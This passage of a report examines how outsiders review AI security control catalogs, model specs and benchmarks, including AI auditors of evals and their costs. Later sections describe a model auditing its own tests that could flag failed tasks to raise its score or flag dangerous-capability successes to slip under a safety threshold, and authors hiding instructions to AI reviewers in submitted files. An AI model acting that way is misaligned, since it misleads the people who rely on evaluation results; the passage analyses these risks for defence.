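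To find duplicates, a reviewer has to compare controls with each other, and n controls make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Version 1.0 of AISVS has 191 requirements, according to OWASP, so there are 18,145 pairs, which would take about 50 hours to compare at ten seconds each. A listing for a June 2026 OWASP talk still described the standard as having more than 400 requirements (OWASP, 2026), which would take over 220 hours. Sorting the requirements by topic first saves most of this work. If 400 requirements are sorted into 20 equal groups, comparing the 3,800 pairs within groups takes about 11 hours, though the reviewer will miss duplicates that ended up in different groups.

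*付録 D* ("Appendix D"), a Japanese edition of an inventory from an earlier AISVS draft, sorts the controls in this way. It lists confidence scoring in one chapter and again, as uncertainty quantification, in another. One control also appears to contradict others. It requires organisations to delete personal data from logs and backups too, while the others require logs that nobody can alter and backups that nobody can overwrite. An organisation can meet both requirements, for example by encrypting each person's records with a separate key and destroying that key on request, but a reader who sees only one chapter at a time won't notice the conflict.

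Vague wording is easier to find, because a reviewer can test it on a specific case. NIST's outline recommends scanning for vulnerabilities after "significant" changes to the model. One of its example systems screens job applicants and learns from interview results. If the company updates that model every week, one assessor may count each update as significant and expect 52 scans a year, while another may expect none.

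Some wording gives an assessor no way to check whether an organisation has acted. Under least privilege, the outline has organisations "consider" giving each training pipeline its own identity. An organisation could prove it did so with the minutes of a meeting, even if it rejected the idea. Under a control on quality, organisations are expected not to deploy models that miss the quality metrics they set for themselves. An assessor can check this easily, but a company with a low enough standard will always pass.

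Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, gave the need for guidelines that organisations can assess consistently as one reason for the project. Reviewers could test this before publication. Two assessors would receive the same draft control and the same evidence from a real or invented company, and decide separately whether the company passes. Raw agreement can be misleading here. If each assessor passes 80% of cases at random, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Statisticians correct for this with kappa:

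κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the assessors agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 68% by chance, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That would be a poor result for a control that determines who gets a certificate.

The hardest part of reviewing a control is establishing whether it does any good. For example, the AISVS inventory includes training a model on human feedback to align it. An auditor can confirm that a company did the training, but that doesn't show that the model behaves well. For technical safeguards such as filters, researchers can run the same attacks with and without the safeguard. For a safeguard like a review board, they would have to compare organisations that have one with organisations that don't. If 10% of organisations had a serious incident each year and a control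 halved that to 5%, a study would need about 430 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to account for general security spending, which is probably higher at organisations that adopt controls voluntarily.

OWASP accompanies AISVS with a wiki that lists, for each requirement, the attacks it addresses, ways to verify it, and notes on immature tools and open research questions. This helps reviewers distinguish reasons to expect a benefit from evidence that there is one. But someone has to keep both the 191 requirements and the notes on them up to date.

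### Three ways to collect comments

The three catalogs compared below differ mainly in when outsiders can comment and who can see what became of the comments.

| | NIST overlays | CSA AI Controls Matrix | OWASP AISVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 11 sample controls and 48 more proposed, for predictive AI | 247 control objectives | 191 requirements |
| Who writes it | NIST staff | A working group open to anyone | Volunteers and project leaders |
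| When outsiders can comment | 36 days for the January 2026 outline, plus a workshop and continuing discussion on Slack | During peer reviews with closing dates | At any time, on GitHub |
| Revisions | Concept in August 2025, outline in January 2026, final version planned for 2027 | Version 1.0 in July 2025, version 1.1 in June 2026 | Version 1.0 in 2026, next minor version in progress |

NIST published the outline on 8 January 2026 and asked for comments by 13 February, but promised chances to comment on later drafts. Commenting early has advantages because NIST hasn't yet settled the structure. But the outline had worked text for only 11 controls, and none of it changed the underlying requirements. Ten only added discussion, and one also recommended how often to do something. Commenters could judge the approach, but not whether the finished overlay would have gaps.

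The process is also slow. NIST first aimed to publish a full draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and later moved the target to April–June 2026. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project and updated its page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which still listed nothing newer than the January outline. The page doesn't show who commented or how NIST responded. According to a footnote in the outline, NIST reduced the example systems from four to two after the concept paper, but the footnote doesn't indicate whether a commenter had asked for that.

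The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, publishes its AI Controls Matrix with guidance and tables that match its controls to other standards. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced the first version, with 243 controls in 18 domains, and called it "the new gold standard for responsible AI governance". Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 still has 18 domains, and describes the accompanying assessment and audit materials as the more important part of the release. The net gain of four controls doesn't show how many of the others changed.

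CSA also asks for separate reviews of the supporting documents. One of these is a table that matches the matrix to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, the public could comment on the table until 10 July 2025, the day CSA announced the matrix itself. A reviewer who compares the two line by line is well placed to notice a missing control, but by then it was too late to add one to the first version.

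Another review covered the guidance for carrying out each control. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation Guideline* asks reviewers whether the guidance is realistic for cloud providers, model providers, application providers, companies that orchestrate AI services, and customers. If all 243 controls applied to all five groups, reviewers would have 1,215 combinations to check, which would take about 100 hours at five minutes each. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls* tells potential members that they can spend as little as 15 minutes helping with a nearly finished publication. This low threshold probably attracts more people, and 15 minutes is enough to comment on a familiar control. But at five minutes each, it is only enough to check three combinations, so the total number of reviewers is little evidence that anyone has read a particular control carefully.

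OWASP handles AISVS much like open source software. Anyone can open an issue, and the project leaders may then ask for a pull request. The discussion is public, so readers can often find out later why the wording changed. Once OWASP releases a version, it locks the files and continues in a new folder, so an organisation can work from a fixed text while others correct the next one.

### One control from draft to release

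The history of one AISVS requirement, C9.4.3, shows what this kind of review catches. In early March 2026, it required the logs of AI agents to be tamper-evident, meaning that alterations leave traces, and to record enough to reconstruct who did what with whose permission.

In *Add cryptographic hash chaining as tamper evidence option for C9.4.3* (2026), the GitHub user mattijsmoens proposed listing hash chaining as one more way to reveal tampering with logs. In a hash chain, each log record includes a short fingerprint computed from the record before it. If someone changes an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next record. The contributor cited their own software as a reference implementation.

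One reviewer replied that "tamper-evident" already expressed the intent and that the standard didn't need such detail. Jim Manico, the project's founder, also wanted to avoid prescriptive controls on logging, which OWASP's standard for ordinary web applications already covered. He suggested two shorter wordings. Rico Komenda, now also a project leader, then noticed that two other requirements, in different chapters, meant more or less the same thing. He proposed changes to remove the overlap, and the project adopted them.

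The proposal went into the draft on 24 March, 11 days after it arrived. It conflicted with Komenda's changes and left the draft with two different requirements numbered C9.4.3. Komenda noticed this the same day and kept only the longer one because it covered more, so the draft now contained the detail that two reviewers had wanted to leave out.

Nobody in the discussion questioned the contributor's claim that a hash chain detects tampering "even if the storage layer is compromised". This isn't true of a simple hash chain, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can change a record and recompute every later fingerprint. To detect that, the organisation needs a copy of a recent fingerprint somewhere the attacker can't reach, or a signature the attacker can't forge. The reviewers were good at judging whether the text fitted the rest of the standard, but the discussion also needed someone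 with expertise in cryptography.

By June, that detail was gone and the requirement listed only what a log record must contain. *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (RicoKomenda, 2026) moved it and 11 other logging requirements into a single chapter, so that users could find them in one place. RicoKomenda merged the change himself on 19 June. The page shows no comments from anyone else, though the leaders may have discussed it elsewhere.

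As a result, the remaining requirements in the old chapter received new numbers. In version 1.0, C9.4.3 is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule", which is unrelated to logs. A supplier that promised in March to meet C9.4.3 promised to meet a different requirement. OWASP warns about this and recommends citing requirements with their version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3.

The credentials requirement also became weaker between the earlier inventory and the release. The inventory covered rapid revocation as well as rotation, and listed failing to replace credentials after a suspected compromise as a common mistake. The released sentence is shorter and easier to assess, but an organisation that replaces its credentials every five years meets it, even if stolen ones keep working in the meantime, unless another requirement covers that case.

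A heavy workload may explain why one person could move 12 requirements without a visible second opinion. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence. The hash chain proposal of 13 March was number 145 and the logging change of 19 June was number 978, so the project received about 8.5 new items a day between those dates. SourcePulse's *AISVS by OWASP* later counted 135 pull requests and 64 issues in 30 days. If a second person spent 20 minutes on each pull request, reviews would take 45 hours a month, or about 11 for each of the four project leaders. At an hour per pull request, they would take each leader about 34 hours a month. Some of these changes were surely trivial, and some came from the leaders themselves, but someone else would still need to check the leaders' changes.

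### Practitioners and companies with products to sell

Control catalogs attract people who work in security, many of whom comment as volunteers. The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP guide to AI security, names 83 contributors from 25 countries and lists employers for many of them. Its founder works for the Software Improvement Group, and other contributors work for the consulting firm Accenture and the security firm Trail of Bits. Contributors can apply to join a closed group of authors, and anyone can ask questions on GitHub.

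CSA asks about operational realities to learn what practitioners know from their jobs, such as what evidence an auditor will accept. But the discussion of C9.4.3 contains little of this knowledge. Nobody described trying to produce the logs, what it cost, or whether the logs helped after an incident. The comments relied on knowledge of the standard, which a volunteer who has read all of it can supply as well as a practitioner can.

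One discussion isn't enough to show whether practitioners add more than other volunteers. A fair test would give the same draft to people who run AI systems and to people who have only studied the catalog. It would then count how many of each group's objections still looked right after several organisations had tried to adopt the controls. Practitioners would probably be better at finding unworkable controls and worse at finding duplicates in chapters outside their own job.

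Some practitioners also work for companies that sell products a control can make more attractive. Precize, a security company, said in *Cloud Security Alliance's brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)* that it was pleased to be a named contributor to the matrix. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), a sister project of the AI Exchange, has commercial sponsors and publishes a guide to security products. It reported that larger companies had bought five former sponsors, including Lakera and Prompt Security, and took this as a sign of how much its frameworks had shaped the market.

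This is a conflict of interest, because a company can help fund the project that buyers use to decide which threats to worry about. But it doesn't show that companies dominate the comments or get the wording they want. The hash chain proposal is the only case here where a control is visibly linked to a contributor's software. Reviewers resisted it as too detailed, and it was gone within three months. Companies that sell defences also see many real attacks, so a catalog that excluded them would lose some of its best-informed reviewers.

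To measure dominance, someone would have to classify every comment by the commenter's employer and record whether it changed the text. Counting comments isn't enough. Suppose vendors submit 60 comments and the editors accept 30% of them, while users of AI systems submit ten and the editors accept 70%. Vendors would account for 18 changes and users for seven, even though the editors favoured users. The remedy would be to recruit more users to comment, because treating vendors more strictly wouldn't produce more comments from users. OWASP's public discussions make this kind of count possible in principle, at least where contributors use their real names. Comments sent by email are much harder to trace.

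### Outside comments on model specs

Companies that write safety specs have more control over them than editors have over a catalog, because the companies also train the models. OpenAI collected comments on the first draft of its Model Spec through an online form in 2024, and in February 2025 it put the spec in the public domain under the CC0 licence. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude under the same licence in January 2026. Anyone may therefore copy, change and reuse either text, but their changes don't affect ChatGPT or Claude unless OpenAI or Anthropic adopts them.

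*Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more systematic attempt by OpenAI to get outside views. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked answers to prompts on contested topics and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with what the spec implied and found that participants largely agreed with the spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible.

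This lets outsiders trace some changes, which is more than NIST's project page offers. However, the participants judged answers and didn't review the document. Someone can prefer the answer that the spec implies without noticing that two of the spec's rules conflict. A sample of 1,000 can estimate an overall percentage to within about three points, but a country with 20 participants would have a margin of about 22 points. OpenAI also chose the prompts and decided which disagreements mattered.

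Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments while it wrote the 2026 constitution, and said it hoped an outside community would form to criticise such documents. Readers can't tell from the published text which passages the experts changed. The effect of a 2023 consultation is easier to trace. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. Anthropic later added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

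### Stress-testing a spec

A reviewer can read a spec for months and still not think of a request that brings two of its principles into conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate many such requests.

The researchers started from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in conversations. They paired the values and had language models write requests whose answers couldn't fully serve both. For example, a request might set a company's profits against fairness to poorer customers. Some versions were neutral, while others came from a user who already favoured one of the values. This produced more than 300,000 requests. Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed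 each value. The models disagreed significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

A clear rule should lead different models to behave similarly, so requests on which they diverge are good places to look for a missing or ambiguous rule. Disagreement between different companies' models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, is weak evidence of a problem with the rules, because the models learned from different documents. Disagreement between models that one company trained on the same spec is stronger evidence, though it can also mean that training worked better for one model than another.

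The researchers tested the idea on five OpenAI models and the Model Spec. All five broke the spec 5 to 13 times as often on requests with high disagreement as on other requests. In some of these cases, principles in the spec contradicted each other, so any answer would break one of them. In others, the spec was too coarse to distinguish an excellent answer from a barely acceptable one.

This can save reviewers a lot of time even if the signal is unreliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests expose a defect in a spec, and models disagree on 60 of those and on 90 of the other 900. A reviewer who reads only the 150 disagreements will find a defect in 40% of them, compared with 10% for requests chosen at random. But the reviewer will miss the other 40 defects, because the models agreed on those requests. Models trained on similar text may well interpret a rule in the same unintended way.

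Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also disagreed about whether answers broke the spec, with a kappa of only 0.42. If half of the answers had counted as violations, that kappa would mean two judges agreed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement came from different readings of the same wording, which is a reason to revise that wording. Three human experts might not have agreed much more often, but the result doesn't show this either way because all the judges were models.

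Anthropic's constitution is probably harder to test in this way than the Model Spec. OpenAI ranks instructions and attaches worked examples, so a judge can often point to the rule that an answer broke. Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons and leaves Claude to weigh them. Two different answers can both be reasonable applications of the same text, in which case disagreement isn't a defect.

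Even a perfect score would show only that people and models apply a spec consistently. If OpenAI replaced its guidance on medical questions with a rule to refuse all of them, models would disagree less, judges would easily recognise violations, and sick people would get worse help. Testing more scenarios wouldn't reveal that mistake, because the mistake is in the rule's purpose. Surveys can show how many people object to a rule, and experts can predict its consequences, but someone still has to decide which consequences matter most. For both specs, the company that trains the model makes that decision.

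## What AI reviewers can take over

Much of a benchmark review is checking whether the instructions, reference answer, scorer and environment agree. Language models can do this quickly and cheaply. How much reviewing time they save depends on how many defects they miss and how many of their reports people still have to check.

### An automated audit, step by step

Auto Benchmark Audit, the tool used in the audit of 168 benchmarks, starts from a benchmark's name and a link to its code or data. Wang and colleagues split the work between two AI agents. One downloads the repository, the dataset and, if it can find it, the paper. It then writes and runs a short program that lists every task in a standard format, with the instructions, the reference answer, and the locations of the tests, the environment files and the reference solution. It also notes where to find the scoring code.

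The other agent, the auditor, examines one task per session, so its assessment of one task can't influence its assessment of the next. Its prompt tells it to open every listed file before making a claim. It compares what the instructions require with what the tests accept, and checks whether the environment allows the approach the instructions describe. If the evidence doesn't support a defect, it should report nothing.

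The auditor can also read the test results and transcripts of models attempting the task. When it audited the files alone, it caught on average only 53% of the major issues that it found with transcripts.

For each defect, the auditor reports the type, the severity, the files that contain the evidence, the effect on scores and a suggested repair. In one Terminal-Bench task, the instructions gave a program's inputs by position, but the test supplied them as named options. A maintainer who knows which two files to open can probably confirm the mismatch within minutes. An audit without transcripts costs about $0.60 per task.

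*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which has a simpler design. It puts the instructions, reference solution, scorer and environment settings into a single prompt. The model works out what the task requires, checks each part, then merges findings that the same fix would resolve. Ordinary code also runs some fixed checks.

BenchGuard found mismatches that several rounds of human review had missed in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis. In one task, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution used another. Another task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the scorer checked for the drugs' names.

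Wang and colleagues compared Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard using the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Experts had previously corrected 24 defects in part of BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of them and BenchGuard found 13. Each tool found 10 of 12 known defects in ScienceAgentBench. These differences are too small to show which design is better.

### How often the auditors are right

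Precision is the share of reported defects that are real. Wang and colleagues measured it by having people check samples of the findings.

| Findings checked | Number | Confirmed in full | Including partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major issues in 12 benchmarks, without transcripts | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor issues in the same benchmarks, without transcripts | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major issues in SWE-bench Verified, with transcripts | 25 | 92% | 96% |
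| Findings on seven Terminal-Bench tasks that the maintainers' repairs had left alone, with transcripts | 11 | 73% | 82% |

If a maintainer accepted every finding at a precision of 73%, about one in four repairs would be unnecessary or misdirected. The higher figure for SWE-bench Verified may be due to the transcripts, but that sample covers only one benchmark, and its tasks may be easier to judge.

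OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared AI agents with people more directly. Five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before reading the AI analysis. OpenAI reports that, for the tasks that the agents and a supervising researcher had marked as broken, the engineers' categories overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The engineers marked more tasks as broken, and the largest gap was in tests that accept incomplete solutions. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A team that relied on agents alone would therefore probably miss many of the defects that inflate scores.

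Accuracy also varies with the kind of defect. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI scanners on transcripts from benchmarks in Inspect Evals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the transcripts in which a model could pass by guessing, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of those in which a broken tool had affected the attempt.

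GPT-5.4 did better on broken tools, catching 74% of the affected transcripts and correctly clearing 89% of the others. But broken tools were rare, so the 11% of unaffected transcripts it wrongly flagged outnumbered the affected ones it caught. Going by the researchers' figures, only about one in six of its flags was right.

The scanners raised many false flags because they lacked context. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, deliberately omits some software packages so that agents have to install them. The scanners flagged this as a fault. They also flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript for access to hidden information, although finding such information is part of hacking a server. Someone who knows these benchmarks could dismiss whole groups of flags at once.

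The scanners also found real defects. In one CORE-Bench task, the model was supposed to run a series of programs and read two labels from the resulting plot. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the plotting code instead.

Models show a similar pattern when they check benchmarks for Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that two models found most of the known errors but raised many false alarms. They were much better at catching explicit mismatches than at noticing that a formal statement had lost the original problem's meaning.

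Most of these figures come from models released in early 2026 or before. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra would probably do better, but they won't help where the auditor lacks information, such as a benchmark author's reason for leaving out a package.

### Why recall is hard to measure

Recall is the share of real defects that an auditor reports. Measuring it requires a complete list of a benchmark's defects. The benchmark's authors are usually best placed to write that list, but they overlooked the defects, so researchers have to use incomplete lists.

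Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed 21 defects of the kind that Auto Benchmark Audit looks for without seeing its audit, so their fixes provide an independent check on it. Using transcripts, the auditor found 14 of the defects (67%), or 17 counting partial matches. With so few defects, the true rate for full matches could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 83%. One of the defects it missed was leftover files that let agents cheat.

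Lists of repairs also leave out whatever the repairers missed. In one BIXBench task, the reference program dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models that Tu and colleagues tested noticed this, but the experts hadn't corrected it, so the finding counted as a mismatch. Tu and colleagues found the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects in their own audit, and the benchmark's developers then confirmed them, so a defect that the audit missed couldn't be on the list or count as a miss.

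OpenAI's engineers didn't review any of the 445 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the automated filter had passed. If they had read a random 60 of these and found nothing wrong, they could have concluded that probably fewer than 5% of the 445, or about 22 tasks, were broken.

Scale AI and Reflection AI later reviewed the whole benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI audits flagged 200 tasks, the same number that OpenAI's agents had marked as broken. Engineers checked every flag and found that the flags on 45 tasks were wrong. A final review covered all 731 tasks, and the team repaired or discarded 480 of them, only 157 of which were among the 200 flagged.

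Many of the later repairs only changed grading scripts, for example to stop them running unrelated tests, so the audits didn't necessarily miss two thirds of the serious defects. But the final review repaired 94 tasks mainly because the instructions left out something the tests required, compared with 25 that the team had repaired because of confirmed flags. The final review may have used a stricter standard, but a maintainer still shouldn't treat an unflagged task as sound.

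Measuring recall on transcripts also takes a lot of human time. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten contains a case, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts. At 40 minutes per long transcript, that takes about 670 hours for one kind of defect.

### How many hours are left for people

Wang and colleagues' audit reported 14,024 major issues. If a person needs 30 minutes to confirm or reject each one, checking them all would take about 7,000 hours, or nearly four years for one full-time reviewer, and cost about $350,000 at $50 an hour. These estimates exclude repairing the tasks. The AI audit of all 34,285 tasks would cost about $21,000 at $0.60 per task.

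Thirty minutes per task may be too optimistic. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks, or about two hours per task. Those hours included second reviews of the most important flags and perhaps some of the repair work. At the same rate, reviewing the 8,819 tasks in which Wang and colleagues' audit found major issues would take about 17,800 hours.

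Checking a sample takes far less time. People could estimate the auditor's precision to within five percentage points by checking about 300 randomly chosen findings, which would take about 150 hours at 30 minutes each. A maintainer would then know roughly what share of the findings are correct, but not which of the unchecked ones are wrong.

People can also check only the findings on which two AI auditors disagree. Suppose 73% of the 14,024 findings are real, and a second AI auditor rejects 70% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. The two auditors would then disagree on about 3,700 findings, which would take people about 1,800 hours to check. Of the roughly 10,350 findings left unchecked, 11% would be false.

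| What people check | Amount | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task with a major issue | 8,819 tasks | 2 hours | 17,800 |
| Every major issue | 14,024 findings | 30 minutes | 7,000 |
| Findings on which two auditors disagree | 3,700 findings | 30 minutes | 1,800 |
| A random sample | 300 findings | 30 minutes | 150 |

These savings apply to confirming reports. None of them reveals defects that both auditors missed.

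Some findings need little human checking because a program can test them. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit in which a second model tries to refute each finding, seeing only the finding and the source code. The audit then runs the scorer to confirm defects. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, the audit confirmed that the scorers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One scorer graded lists of genes but didn't deduct points for wrong genes, so a model could add as many as it liked.

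Running the scorer provides strong evidence when everyone agrees which answers are right, but it can't establish the correct answer to a disputed virology question. For another benchmark, the *Veritas* audit removed one piece from each reference solution and checked whether the rest still received full marks. A person may still have to judge whether the removed piece mattered.

### AI scans of curl

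The maintainers of curl have checked AI findings in detail, and their results show how much precision depends on what counts as correct.

In May 2026, the curl project received a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his security team spent several hours on them and agreed with one, a low-severity one. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

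Stenberg saw little sign that Mythos was better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. But those tools had already found the easier bugs, so the comparison is biased against Mythos.

Anthropic also runs the scanning service that reported 45 vulnerabilities in November, of which the curl team confirmed five. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. The service's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for problems of any kind. curl had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure.

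The scanner was good at finding errors in the code but poor at judging how much they mattered. AI auditors of evals would probably have the same strength and weakness. An AI auditor can show that a scorer rejects an unusual answer format, but to judge how much that matters, a maintainer has to know whether models ever use that format and whether the score informs a release decision.

The scan also created a lot of work. Stenberg spread the reports over several days to protect his team. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. When he wrote about it, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing.

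### AI feedback to conference reviewers

A model can also help human reviewers do their job better. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the ICLR 2025 conference. About half of the reviews, chosen at random, received private comments from an AI system that looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The reviewers could ignore the comments.

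Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because it leaves out reviews that the system classified as already good enough. If reviewers had revised none of those, the rate among all reviews chosen for feedback would be 22%, still 13 percentage points above the control group. That is a large effect for a system that costs about 50 cents per review.

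In a blind comparison, researchers found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Reviewers and authors also wrote longer replies to each other in the discussion after the reviews.

However, the system was not meant to add new criticisms, and the experiment didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors in the papers. A clearer review of a benchmark paper can still miss a wrong answer key. For an eval library, a more useful version would ask reviewers who approve a scorer what wrong answers they tested it on.

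### Shared blind spots

An AI auditor may miss the same errors in an answer key as the model under test if the two were trained on similar data.

The BIXBench results are some evidence that AI reviewers tend to miss the same defects. Each of the five models that Tu and colleagues tested found between 33% and 54% of the 24 defects. Together they found 83%, which is much more than any one model found but less than the roughly 95% expected if their successes had been independent.

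*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares models with people on 104 difficult cases. Two groups of people agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.59), while agreement between people and models was only 0.19 to 0.32. But the researchers deliberately included every case on which the two models disagreed. At least one model had to disagree with the human verdict on each of those cases, so the low agreement partly reflects how the researchers chose them.

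Human reviewers also miss problems, as the dropped samples in BIXBench show, but they seem to miss different ones than models do. A project therefore gains more by combining an AI auditor with a human expert than by adding a sixth model. The expert should solve some tasks before seeing the AI's findings, as OpenAI's engineers did, because people who see the findings first may look only where the model looked.

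Calculations can also catch errors that a model misses when reading. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses numerical checks to test translations of mathematical statements into formal language. In one dataset, this method flagged 41 translations labeled "correct", all of which had real defects.

### When a model audits its own tests

Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as their auditor and chose some of the benchmarks from the report that announced the model. If a model tends to flag tasks it can't solve as broken, removing those tasks raises its score. For example, if it passes 80 of 100 tasks and flags 10 of the 20 it failed, removing those 10 raises its score from 80% to 89%.

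On an eval of dangerous capabilities, the harmful bias would be in the other direction. If a model passed 50 of 100 tasks and flagged ten of its successes as invalid, its score would fall from 50% to 44% (40 of 90), which could put it below a safety threshold.

Wang and colleagues checked whether their auditor's additional findings from transcripts came mainly from failed attempts. On most of the benchmarks they did not, since the auditor also flagged many tasks that the agent had passed. This suggests that the auditor isn't simply biased against failed tasks, but it doesn't test whether a model treats its own attempts differently from other models' attempts.

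A project can reduce the risk by using an auditor from a different company and removing the name of the tested model from the transcripts. For a high-stakes eval, people should confirm every finding that would change whether a model crosses the threshold. There are usually few of these, so confirming them takes much less work than confirming all findings.

### Submissions written to pass the audit

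An author who knows a model will review an eval can tailor the submission to that model. The crudest way is to hide instructions to the reviewer in a file, much as ICML's organisers hid phrases in papers to catch reviewers who used language models. Auto Benchmark Audit's file collector reads the benchmark's documentation and passes notes to the auditor, so a misleading claim in the documentation could influence the auditor even if the auditor never opens the original file.

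Honest authors can also weaken the audit. Suppose an eval has 30 defects, and a public auditor can detect 20 of them. The author runs the auditor, fixes all 20 and submits the eval. These fixes make the eval much better, but the maintainers can no longer learn much by running the same auditor, because it finds none of the ten remaining defects.

Maintainers can respond by using a different model and prompt from the public ones, and by testing the scorer with wrong answers that the author hasn't seen. They also need people to review a random sample of the submissions that pass. Even Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, which contains the project's instructions for AI agents, warns that automatic transcript analysis "may miss nuanced issues". If people fully review one in ten accepted submissions, an author with five accepted submissions has a 41% chance of having at least one fully reviewed.

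## How projects limit what they review and pay for the rest

Even with help from AI reviewers, an open project may receive more work than its people can check. It can then check less of what arrives, accept less, or pay for more hours of review. Inspect Evals has tried all three since autumn 2025.

### The Inspect Evals register

By May 2026, the Inspect Evals library held more than 120 evals. The project gives two reasons for no longer taking evaluation code into its own repository. The technical reason is that two evals in one package may need different versions of the same outside software. Results are reproducible only if those versions stay fixed, but fixing them led to conflicts.

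The other reason is that the maintainers concluded that thorough checks on every submission wouldn't scale. Users wanted reliable evals, and the maintainers knew no easy way to guarantee reliability without such checks, but requiring them created "unreasonable amounts of friction" for contributors.

Since 8 May, authors have submitted to Inspect Evals only a short file that points to a fixed version of their code. Mechanical checks on this file limit each pull request to ten evals and reject duplicate names. Under the register's user guide, Claude reviews new entries and changes to an entry's code version, tasks, title or description. Maintainers can override Claude's objections, even those about security. An update that changes only the reported scores skips Claude's review, so a wrong score can reach the library's documentation unless the person who merges the update notices it.

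The register saves reviewing time partly by preventing upkeep from growing. In the earlier hypothetical project, growing from 120 evals to 200 meant that upkeep took all 100 hours of review time a month. If the additional 80 evals stay in their authors' repositories, upkeep stays at 60 hours and the maintainers have 40 left for everything else.

The maintainers compare the change to the history of Helm, a tool for installing applications on Kubernetes. Helm's packages, called charts, also started in a single repository that grew too large. Chart authors now keep them in their own repositories, and people find them through a catalogue called Artifact Hub. The comparison fits the technical problem better than the quality problem, because a broken chart often fails to install, so its user notices, but an eval with a faulty scorer still produces a plausible score.

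### Who checks a registered eval

Authors now bear most of the responsibility and vouch for the eval at each new version they submit. Pinning the version protects users from unannounced changes, but it also preserves defects. If an author repairs a scorer, people who follow the library's instructions will keep running the faulty one until someone updates the entry.

Users who need more assurance have to check the eval themselves. Whether this takes more work than central review depends on how many of them there are. Suppose a proper check takes ten hours and 20 evals arrive, of which 15 never attract a serious user. The maintainers would need 200 hours to check all 20. If each of the other five attracts two serious users who do their own checks, those users work 100 hours in total. If each attracts six, they work 300. Central review saves work on popular evals but wastes it on evals that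 nobody relies on, and maintainers can't always predict which evals will be popular.

Quality labels could reduce the duplication. Inspect Evals wants most quality checks to inform users without blocking a listing, and it is considering a checklist or a single score for each eval. It may later set minimum standards for admission. When it explained the change, it described its existing checks on outside evals as "fairly minimal".

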